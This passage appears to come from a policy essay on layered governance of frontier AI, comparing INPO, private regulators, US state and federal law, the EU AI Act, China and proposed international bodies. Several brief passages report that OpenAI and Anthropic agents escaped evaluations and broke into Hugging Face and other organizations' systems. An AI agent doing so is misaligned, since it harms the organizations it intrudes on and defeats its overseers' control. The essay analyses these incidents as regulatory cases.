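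Unplanned emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. Rees's work is a case study without a comparison group, and the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own rules in the same years, so the improvement can't all be attributed to INPO.

INPO's peer pressure also depended on the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. INPO had criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant hadn't changed enough. In 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the company's directors a harsh assessment of their managers, and the top executives soon left. Rees describes the commission as the "gorilla in the closet", which INPO rarely had to mention because everybody knew it was there.

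INPO comes closer to a nested layer than anything in AI. Its members run it, it does work that no single nuclear plant could do, and a higher layer backs it. AI developers also have some reason to see themselves as dependent on each other's safety, since a disaster at one could bring harsh rules for all.

But American nuclear operators in the 1980s mostly sold electricity as regional monopolies, so a company that helped its neighbour run a safer plant lost no customers. An AI developer that shared its best methods or waited for a rival to catch up on safety might lose a great deal. The nuclear operators also knew what a well-run reactor looked like, and inspectors could compare any plant with dozens of similar ones. AI evaluators have no settled standard, and the systems they inspect change every few months.

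### Licensed private regulators

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, a policy researcher at several American think tanks, proposed that a government commission license several private bodies to write safety standards and audit AI developers once a year. A developer could choose to join one of these bodies. If it was certified, victims could not bring tort claims (lawsuits for damages) against it over harm that its customers caused by misusing its models. The developer would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.

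This design is nested in several respects. The commission checks the private bodies without writing their rules, the private bodies set standards, and developers work out how to meet them. Ball wants several private bodies so they can compete and try different methods. He thinks a single government agency would adapt too slowly.

Competition could also produce a race to the laxest standard. Ball proposes a collective penalty to deter this. If a private body ignores serious failings, the commission can revoke its licence, and every developer it certified immediately loses its legal protection. Developers would then have a reason to avoid a lenient body, and perhaps to watch its other clients, much as irrigators watch their neighbours. The threat would weaken if most of the industry joined the same body, because a commission might hesitate to disrupt all the leading developers at once.

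The legal protection is harder to defend. Suppose that protection from lawsuits cut the firm's share of the harm in the earlier invented example from 1% to 0.2%. The firm would then cut its spending on precaution from $2.3 billion to $0.7 billion, and the remaining risk would be five times as high. Certification would have to offset that increase before it reduced risk overall.

Ball reasonably replies that lawsuits are a poor tool for this job. Judges and juries without technical knowledge would set the standards one case at a time, and only about half of the money awarded in American tort cases reaches the victims. He would also keep developers liable for some harms that don't come from misuse, such as fraud by a model that escapes from a test. But a strict standard would still have to replace whatever caution the fear of lawsuits now produces, and private bodies that compete for clients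 have an incentive to make their standards cheap to meet.

Staffing would also be difficult, because the people best able to audit a developer have often worked for one and may own shares in it. Ball suggests making them sell those shares and limiting the proportion of staff who come from the industry.

Because the scheme is voluntary, it gives the least control over the developers that most need oversight. A company that expects few lawsuits, or operates where American courts can't reach it, gains little from joining. INPO's members couldn't opt out in this way, because they needed insurance and a federal licence to run a reactor. Like Ball's plan, Amodei's November proposal for testing by licensed third parties uses private evaluators, but he wants the tests to be mandatory. A regulator would then back the evaluators, as one backed INPO, and developers could no longer avoid oversight by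 declining to join.

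## State, national and European regulators

Amodei's call for mandatory testing depends on a government that will back the evaluators. Governments can also use their power to stop a lower layer from acting. Since December 2025, the Trump administration has tried to stop American states from regulating AI. EU member states, by contrast, agreed in 2024 to let Brussels regulate the most capable models.

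### How a higher layer supports or overrides a lower one

*The State-reinforced self-governance framework* (DeCaro, Schlager and Frimpong Boamah, 2025) develops Ostrom's last two principles, the freedom to organize and nesting, into an account of how governments affect the groups below them. A government can authorize a group to govern itself, require it to do so, fund it or supervise it. It can also use the same legal and financial powers to obstruct the group.

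On their account, a group needs authority to act, responsibility for acting, and resources. A group with authority but no responsibility may do nothing, especially if acting is expensive. Programmes that claim to decentralize often give groups responsibility without authority. In Ghana, irrigation reforms driven by foreign aid gave farmers more duties but little control over money and equipment. An agency with both authority and responsibility can still fail for lack of staff.

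Until 2026, American frontier developers had plenty of authority and money but almost no specific legal responsibility for catastrophic risk.

A government's rule can be a floor, which lower layers may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. Either kind can also have a sunset, a date on which it expires unless lawmakers renew it.

These ideas grew out of work on six American river basins, where failure to adapt coincided with gaps in the authority, responsibility or resources of the people involved. The framework helps diagnose what is wrong with a particular system, but it doesn't measure how often government support succeeds. DeCaro and colleagues warn that the right mix depends on each group's job, and that strengthening one group can worsen its conflicts with others.

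### What the states require

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and send California summaries of the risks from models they use only internally.

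California law requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. It also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

SB 53 therefore makes companies legally accountable for promises that had been voluntary. Anthropic still writes its own safety policy and can still weaken it, but it now risks a penalty if it ignores the published version. That penalty is small compared with the $4.6 billion that a firm saved in the earlier invented example by taking less precaution than the world would choose.

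New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it closely follows California's law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an office for these reports in the state's Department of Financial Services and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped that ban, so neither New York nor California has a rule that lets it stop a release simply because the model is too dangerous.

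Illinois's SB 315 is similar. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for a federal law, describes the three states' frameworks as sharing requirements and aligning with international approaches.

Two California bills address who should check AI developers. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general license private bodies to certify developers, and would have given certified developers a defence against some injury lawsuits. This is close to Ball's plan for private regulators. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency from January 2027 and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. This addresses a gap in any system that relies on audits, since a bad auditor can make a careless developer look safe.

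States have their own authority, and they evidently learn from one another. But similar laws in three states are polycentric governance without nesting, unless a federal layer adds something the states can't provide.

### The executive order and its later course

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which pursued a similar aim without Congress. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States whose AI laws count as "onerous" also lose access to part of a federal broadband grant programme. To hinder state regulation, the order uses the legal and financial powers that DeCaro and colleagues describe.

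Overriding a state law takes a federal statute, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling; an executive order isn't enough by itself. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comment on a proposed statement that federal rules could displace laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, replied that the FTC has no authority to do this.

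Colorado rewrote its law in May 2026, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it and before any court had ruled. EPIC said the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. The pressure may have led to the rewrite without a legal victory, although Colorado's governor and much of the industry had wanted to change the law before the order was issued. Colorado's act dealt mainly with discrimination by automated systems, so what happened to it is weak evidence of how a court would treat SB 53.

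By the end of November 2026 the administration had neither a court ruling nor a statute that overrode state AI laws in general.

### The case for one national standard

Matt Schruers heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies. In a debate reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he argued that companies need one standard they can follow in all 50 states. He pointed out that some online safety laws require age checks but restrict the personal data needed to make them. Small businesses find such conflicts hardest to manage and may withdraw from some states.

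The chief economist of the CCIA, a tech trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). But about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that rests on the association's own assumptions. The same analysis counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, very few of which concern catastrophic risk.

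The patchwork argument is weakest for frontier developers. Only a few companies train models large enough for SB 53 or the RAISE Act to apply, they can afford lawyers, and the two laws require much the same things.

A better argument is that catastrophic risk is too large for one state to decide on. A developer is unlikely to build a separate model for California, so California's rule in effect also governs the model used by Texans, who can't vote in California. Under McKean's rule, the national government or a higher body should make the decision. The national government also has resources that no state can match, such as classified intelligence and expertise on nuclear and biological weapons.

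Some opponents of broad pre-emption (the overriding of state law by federal law) accept this. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, told the same panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and that states should keep matters such as deepfakes and children's safety. In November 2026 the National Governors Association took a similar position, leaving national and international risks to the federal government and most uses of AI to the states, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

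### The case against overriding the states

The states acted because Congress hadn't. Fiefia argued that they can try different approaches and give federal lawmakers examples to build on. Although states can't experiment with catastrophes, they can test the reporting rules meant to prevent them. California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour deadline are a small experiment of this kind, because officials can compare how early and how complete each state's reports are.

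The stronger objection is that if the federal government cancels SB 53 before it has a rule of its own, developers will again have authority without responsibility. SB 53 itself bars cities and counties from making new rules on the same subject, but California replaced the local rules with its own.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft that would pre-empt state laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The federal ceiling on state regulation would then expire. Fiefia still thought three years was too long, calling it "a lifetime in AI". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

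The bill they introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. It would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan outlined a different approach, "floor preemption", under which federal law would replace weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in place.

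A federal floor best fits the reasons for nesting. Under a floor, a developer has to meet the stricter of the federal and state rules, so a federal mistake can't cancel a state's precaution. But somebody must decide which rule is stricter, which can be difficult. A state might require faster reports than federal law does but about fewer kinds of incident, and a court could reasonably call either law more protective. A floor also preserves some of the patchwork of state rules that the industry wants to remove.

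Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't accepted her changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her new version would also require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but with 56 Senate seats they are short of the 60 votes that most bills need. Overriding a presidential veto would take two-thirds of each chamber.

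### OpenAI's blueprint and the White House accord

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states develop a common approach first and Congress then adopts it for the whole country. The federal law would require risk evaluations, published safety frameworks, yearly outside audits, protection of model weights and enforceable penalties. It would pre-empt state laws on the same frontier risks only once these requirements were in place.

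OpenAI has an interest in having a single regulator, but the sequence is sensible because it leaves no gap between the state laws and the federal one. The proposal would also add to the states' work by having the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI is a federal body that already tests models under voluntary arrangements, and it could draw on classified information.

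CAISI could not block a release, however, and if it missed an evaluation deadline, for example because it was understaffed, the developer could release the model without penalty. The blueprint also asks companies to report critical incidents involving "deployed models". That wording might not have covered an incident a month later, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an internal evaluation.

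On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press reported that the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and that the president would name someone to oversee it. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no law requires the companies to follow it.

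DeCaro and colleagues count informal action of this kind as a form of government support. It could help if the auditors were independent and published their findings, but companies are free to ignore it. The federal government has so far done more to challenge the states than to supply what they lack, and the states have little reason to trust an administration that sues them. The American system passes the first part of the nesting test because the states have real authority, but it mostly fails the other two parts.

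### How the EU divides the work

Under the EU's AI Act, national authorities supervise most AI products and uses, such as software that sorts job applicants. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers build. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that the office has sole authority to enforce the rules for these models, so a French or German regulator can't impose its own penalty under those rules.

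National authorities and the AI Office share some tasks. Both enforce a ban that began on 2 December 2026 on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

The act centralizes model supervision to make the best use of expertise and synergies at Union level, according to the European Commission's *Recital 162*. This is Marshall's argument from capacity. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and under national supervision 27 countries would compete to hire them. McKean's spillover test also supports centralization, because a company that sells a model in one member state in practice sells it in all of them.

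The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The European Commission defines this as large-scale harm from the most advanced models, and gives chemical and biological weapons and loss of control as examples. Developers of these models must test them for weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out that publishing a model under an open licence doesn't exempt its developer, and that developers of models on the market before August 2025 get extra time to comply.

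Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and order corrections (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). A company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion at the 3% rate, which is far more than California can demand but less than the invented firm saved by skimping on precaution. Losing access to the European market could cost a developer much more.

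The AI Office has the authority and responsibility but limited resources. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

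### The code of practice

A voluntary code of practice connects developers' own safety frameworks to the AI Act. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk.

A developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to write a framework that sets out its risk thresholds and safeguards. It gives the framework to the AI Office and later sends a report on each model explaining how it applied the framework. The developer can choose its own methods, but the office can ask whether the result satisfies the law. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies can also refuse to sign and show compliance in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft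 and the French developer Mistral signed the code. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

Regulation of frontier AI comes closest to nesting where governments have made general duties binding, outside experts have turned those duties into procedures, and each developer fits the procedures to its own models. The Seoul commitments of 2024, by contrast, had no regulator to enforce them.

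The weak point is verification. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarized in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and other signatories object that the most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims such as how much computing power a developer used and how its model scored on tests. Without that ability, the AI Office has to rely on what developers tell it, like a syndic who has to ask each farmer how much water he took.

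### The first test of the EU's powers

On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. All the companies replied, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*.

The harder cases are the summer's incidents, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of tests and entered other organizations' systems. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports, from a Euronews investigation, that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents but the office judged them insufficient.

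The AI Act may not cover these incidents. It generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on sale, and some lawyers think the exemption applies here. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the rules don't apply during testing, but said they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. That reading makes sense as policy, since an escaped model does the same damage whether or not its developer has started selling it, but a court may still decide that the Act's text doesn't support it.

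On 6 November the Commission sent both companies more questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had received incident reports but lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A bigger fine for hiding incidents can't make a company report one it hasn't noticed.

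In mid-October, Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted that the Commission had found no breach and imposed no sanction. In November, Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that formal investigations could follow.

The EU does better than the United States on the second part of the nesting test, because the Commission does work that member states would struggle to do separately. Its result on the first part depends on which layers one compares. Member states have no enforcement power over frontier models, so they are not a nested layer in that area, but developers keep real choices under the code. Information still travels upward too slowly and incompletely.

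### China's central direction

In China the central government sets the main rules. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to meet security and content requirements, though models that a company develops but does not offer to the public are exempt. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also undergo a security assessment and register its algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. Provincial offices do part of this work, and cities such as Shenzhen and Shanghai have passed their own AI regulations. But Beijing can take back the powers it delegates, so Marshall would call the system monocentric. It fails the first part of the test but does well on part of the second, because one authority can act across the whole country without fighting its provinces in court. The central government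 may learn of problems late, however, since local officials and companies that depend on its approval have reason to delay bad news.

### Risks that leave the regulator's territory

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. This gives the EU influence over developers in San Francisco and Hangzhou that want European customers. The EU has much less influence over a developer that stays out of that market, even if someone uses its model to attack a European hospital.

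Several leading AI developers have their headquarters and staff in California, so the state can ask about models that they use internally and may never sell. Its law does not apply to developers with no connection to the state.

No regulator can control some dangers once they begin, such as published or stolen model weights and escaped agents. Punto Informatico reports that agents from several organizations attacked European, Australian and American websites. A careful country also remains exposed to a reckless training run elsewhere, and its own developers may cite that run as a reason to go faster. Its regulator can strengthen defences at home but cannot prevent the run without the cooperation of the government where the computers are.

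## International institutions with no authority above them

A government that wants another country to stop a training run can ask, bargain or threaten, but it can't appeal to anyone who could order the other country to stop. People who shared a small commons usually did have someone to appeal to. Spanish law recognizes the judgments of Valencia's water court, and a California judge bound the one holdout in the Raymond Basin.

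The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if both have accepted its authority. The UN Security Council can issue orders that bind every country, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. Two of those members are the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, so the Council can't compel the states that matter most for AI.

So McKean's rule assigns the most dangerous decisions to international institutions that depend on governments' consent, which governments can withdraw. Chatham House argues that the United States has weakened international governance by leaving organizations and agreements, including the World Health Organization. Gomez and colleagues used the World Health Organization's reporting rules as a model for AI incidents.

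### What the existing bodies can do

An international body can inform its members, set standards for them, inspect them or compel them. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, sorts proposals for new bodies into seven models, including scientific consensus-building, enforcement and emergency response. Existing bodies mostly inform and set standards.

| Body | Who belongs | Informs | Sets standards | Inspects | Compels |
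|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of national AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Yes | Advice on testing | No | No |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts; all UN members | Yes | No | No | No |
| Council of Europe convention | Countries that ratify it | Yes | Yes, mainly on human rights | No | Legally binding, but with no court of its own |
| G7 code and OECD reporting | Organizations that volunteer | Yes | Voluntary code | No | No |
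| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Yes | Exchange of testing practices | No | No |

The network of institutes does the most technical work. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States; China is not a member. The members founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

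In July 2026 the network's members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance for outside evaluators. It covers how to choose tests, compare results and draw out a model's full abilities (UK AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). This is useful work for a higher layer, because one country can rely on another's results only if both test in comparable ways. But the network can't make a developer take a test or stop a release after a bad result. The American institute said in February that it would keep advocating for US interests in the network's discussions (NIST, 2026).

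The UN bodies have the widest membership and little power. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel to summarize the evidence on AI each year and a Global Dialogue in which all member states can discuss it. It scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. When the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts in February 2026, the United States voted against the appointments.

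*Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023) had recommended a similarly limited role. It argued that the UN should build consensus and amplify the voices of less powerful countries, because the UN lacks the technical ability to regulate. A country with no AI developer can at least be heard there. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that only a few states participate actively and continuously in the most significant international work on AI. Chatham House warns that the UN's habit of seeking consensus can reduce an agreement to whatever the least willing country will accept.

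The Council of Europe's AI convention is a treaty, so it binds the countries that ratify it. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign, in September 2024. It takes effect after five ratifications, at least three from members of the Council. But it is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and it exempts national security and most research on systems that are not yet available for use. A dangerous training run could therefore fall outside it.

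In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, opened a system for companies to report how they apply the code. About 20 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, took part in the first round. The reports let outsiders compare companies' practices, but nobody inspects the companies to check the reports.

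### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China could do more about catastrophic risk together than any of these larger groups. In May 2026, after a summit in Beijing, both governments said they would start an official dialogue on AI. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they would also work on keeping advanced models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

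At their September summit in Washington, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would share.

Bessent added on 10 November that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day Bessent said the presidents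 had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

An incident channel would be valuable even between rivals, because governments don't have to trust each other's intentions very much to want one. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, a prompt call could keep Beijing from treating the break-in as an attack.

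But each government can use the channel to share only what it knows. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. American developers must report incidents to California, but no federal law requires them to inform the federal government. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but an AI model can become dangerous without causing one.

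This gap is a good argument for nesting. Two presidents can agree to warn each other, but a warning has to start with an engineer who notices something odd, then pass through a company and a regulator. If any of them fails to pass it on, it won't reach the other president.

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may have achieved nearly as much as the US-China relationship allows. He said China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. Yang, Luengo Palomino and colleagues (2026) add in *How national narratives drive AI policy* that the United States, China and the EU start from different national stories about AI, which lead to conflicting policies and make cooperation harder.

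### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a more ambitious design that is explicitly nested. An International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify states, and each state would regulate its own companies. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified states. They could also stop selling those states specialized chips and other things needed to build AI.

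Suppose Canada has joined, and a Canadian company wants to train a very large model. The members have agreed that every training run above a certain size needs a licence and that outsiders must test the model before release. (These rules are only an illustration.) Canada writes them into its own law. A Canadian regulator examines the company's plans and grants the licence, so the company never deals with the IAIO.

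The IAIO's auditors study Canada instead. They compare its law with the standard and check whether the regulator enforces that law. If they are satisfied, Canada gets its certificate, and the company can sell its model in other member countries and buy their chips.

Now suppose the regulator starts granting licences without reading the test results. The IAIO withdraws Canada's certificate, and the other members close their markets to Canadian AI. The company and its Canadian competitors lose their foreign customers, even if their own models are safe, so they all have a reason to press their government to fix the regulator. Dean Ball's plan for private regulators uses a similar collective penalty.

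The IAIO would come closer to Ostrom's nested enterprises than any existing international body. States would keep real authority over their companies, while the IAIO would judge whether each state's rules protected foreigners, because a state has little reason to judge this honestly itself. Other countries can withhold trade from a country that does nothing to provide safety, even though they can't stop it from benefiting from the safety others provide.

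The trade penalty needed to deter cheating depends on how likely the IAIO is to notice it. In the invented example of ten host countries, a host that secretly lowered its standard gained about $1.4 billion. Any larger loss of trade would deter the host if the IAIO were certain to notice, but the loss would have to exceed $7 billion if the chance of noticing were only one in five. Many countries would lose more than that if the world's main markets closed to their AI products, so the threat could work against a medium-sized host. It is less clear that the threat could work against a state that expected to dominate the world economy by getting ahead.

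*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) proposes a different nested arrangement. National courts would handle most violations by companies, and a case would go to the international level only when a state seemed to be breaking the agreement or failing to protect people. This would greatly reduce the international body's work. But courts usually act after harm has occurred, while certification is meant to catch a weak regulator before it does.

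### What aviation's experience suggests

Trager and colleagues took features of their design from the bodies that oversee civil aviation, shipping and money laundering. All three check whether countries adopt good rules, and in some cases whether they enforce them, according to *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023).

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a UN agency with 193 member states. It sets safety standards, and each state licenses its own airlines and pilots. ICAO's auditors visit the states and publish what they find. ICAO cannot fine a country or ground an aircraft, so any penalty has to come from other governments.

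In Thailand, for example, ICAO's auditors found in 2015 that the regulator had not properly checked airlines before licensing them, and ICAO publicly marked the country as a significant safety concern. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines. The United States lowered its own rating of Thailand, which barred Thai airlines from starting new American routes. Thailand created a new regulator and re-examined its airlines. ICAO removed its warning in 2017, but the United States did not restore its rating until 2025.

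No authority above Thailand forced it to change, so the case is evidence that a certification system can work among sovereign states. It also suggests that such a system can work with a weak central body if countries with large markets act on that body's findings.

But aviation had several advantages that AI lacks. An aircraft has to land somewhere, so a country can keep unsafe foreign airlines out of its airports. A country can ban the sale of a foreign AI model and still be attacked by someone using it abroad. Governments also want safe flights for their own citizens, whereas a government that hosts an AI developer may gain from development whose risks fall mostly on foreigners.

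Aviation inspectors also know what to look for, because investigators have spent decades learning why aircraft crash. Even after a terrible crash, the rest of the world can use the lesson. The IAIO would have to set standards before anyone had seen the catastrophe it was trying to prevent.

The military exemption also matters more for AI than for aviation. ICAO's founding treaty covers only civil aircraft. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack likewise exclude systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes, which they expect to need separate rules. A badly maintained bomber rarely endangers airline passengers, but a military AI model that escaped could be as dangerous as a civilian one. A state could also move a risky training run into a military programme to avoid the IAIO's auditors.

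### Where certification would break

Trager and colleagues suggest that a few major countries could start the IAIO and draw in the rest through trade. Whether this works depends a great deal on which countries start it. A poor aviation rating is damaging because it threatens access to the American and European markets. The United States is also home to many of the AI companies that the system most needs to cover.

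If the United States stayed out, members would have to ban goods that contain American AI. These could include office software, phones and the tools their own programmers use. European governments might well decide that the ban would hurt them more than it would hurt the United States. When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). He would presumably be even less willing to let foreign auditors judge American regulators.

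If China stayed out, members would face a similar problem with manufactured goods. A customs officer inspecting a car can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design its brakes. The ban would have to rely on companies' declarations about their suppliers, or cover only products in which the AI is easy to identify. A narrow ban would be easier to enforce but would put less pressure on China.

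Verification is also hard inside the system, because the auditors would have to compare laws that work in different ways. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 17 of the 20 jurisdictions define which general-purpose AI their rules cover. Of these, 15 use a written description or the kind of content the AI produces. Only the EU and South Korea define it by a property of the model and add a numerical threshold. An auditor could check a threshold for computing power fairly objectively, but would have to argue about whether a system fits a description.

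The auditors would also need to know whether a regulator had missed a training run or agreed to ignore one, which is harder than reading its laws. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* notes that some observers have asked whether the world may need to detect and inspect large data centres, somewhat as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. Governments that refuse to let a rival see their most valuable computers could still join for the trade benefits, and the IAIO would then be certifying only their written laws.

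Existing institutions could do some of the work of governing AI. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues for extending to AI the international networks that let one country accept another's accredited inspections. Those networks help most when both sides want the product to pass honestly, and they were not built to catch a government that hides a project.

Control over chips may be the strongest leverage the IAIO could have. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips, a Taiwanese company makes them, and a single Dutch company makes the most advanced machines for printing them. A few governments could therefore make it very hard for an uncertified country to train a frontier model.

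But the same few governments would have to stop withholding chips for other purposes. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, The Straits Times reported. A penalty encourages good behaviour only if good behaviour ends it. China would have little reason to seek a certificate if Washington planned to withhold the chips anyway, and Washington would have to be willing to sell chips to a certified rival that could use them to overtake it.

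### One central body or many

Some scholars want a much stronger central organization than the IAIO proposed by Trager and colleagues. Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, earlier proposed a body with the same initials that would begin as a forum for debate and gain regulatory powers as support grew. They concluded that the most suitable body would be able to make binding rules, settle disputes and enforce its decisions.

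In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) tested that idea against the history of other international institutions. They found two advantages in a central body, which has more influence over states and costs less to take part in. The lower cost matters to poor countries and charities that can't send experts to many separate meetings.

A single authority can also stop agreements from working against each other. From 1987, the Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace ozone-destroying gases with hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Countries took almost three decades to correct this. Cihon and colleagues contrast this case with the World Trade Organization (WTO), which is so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules.

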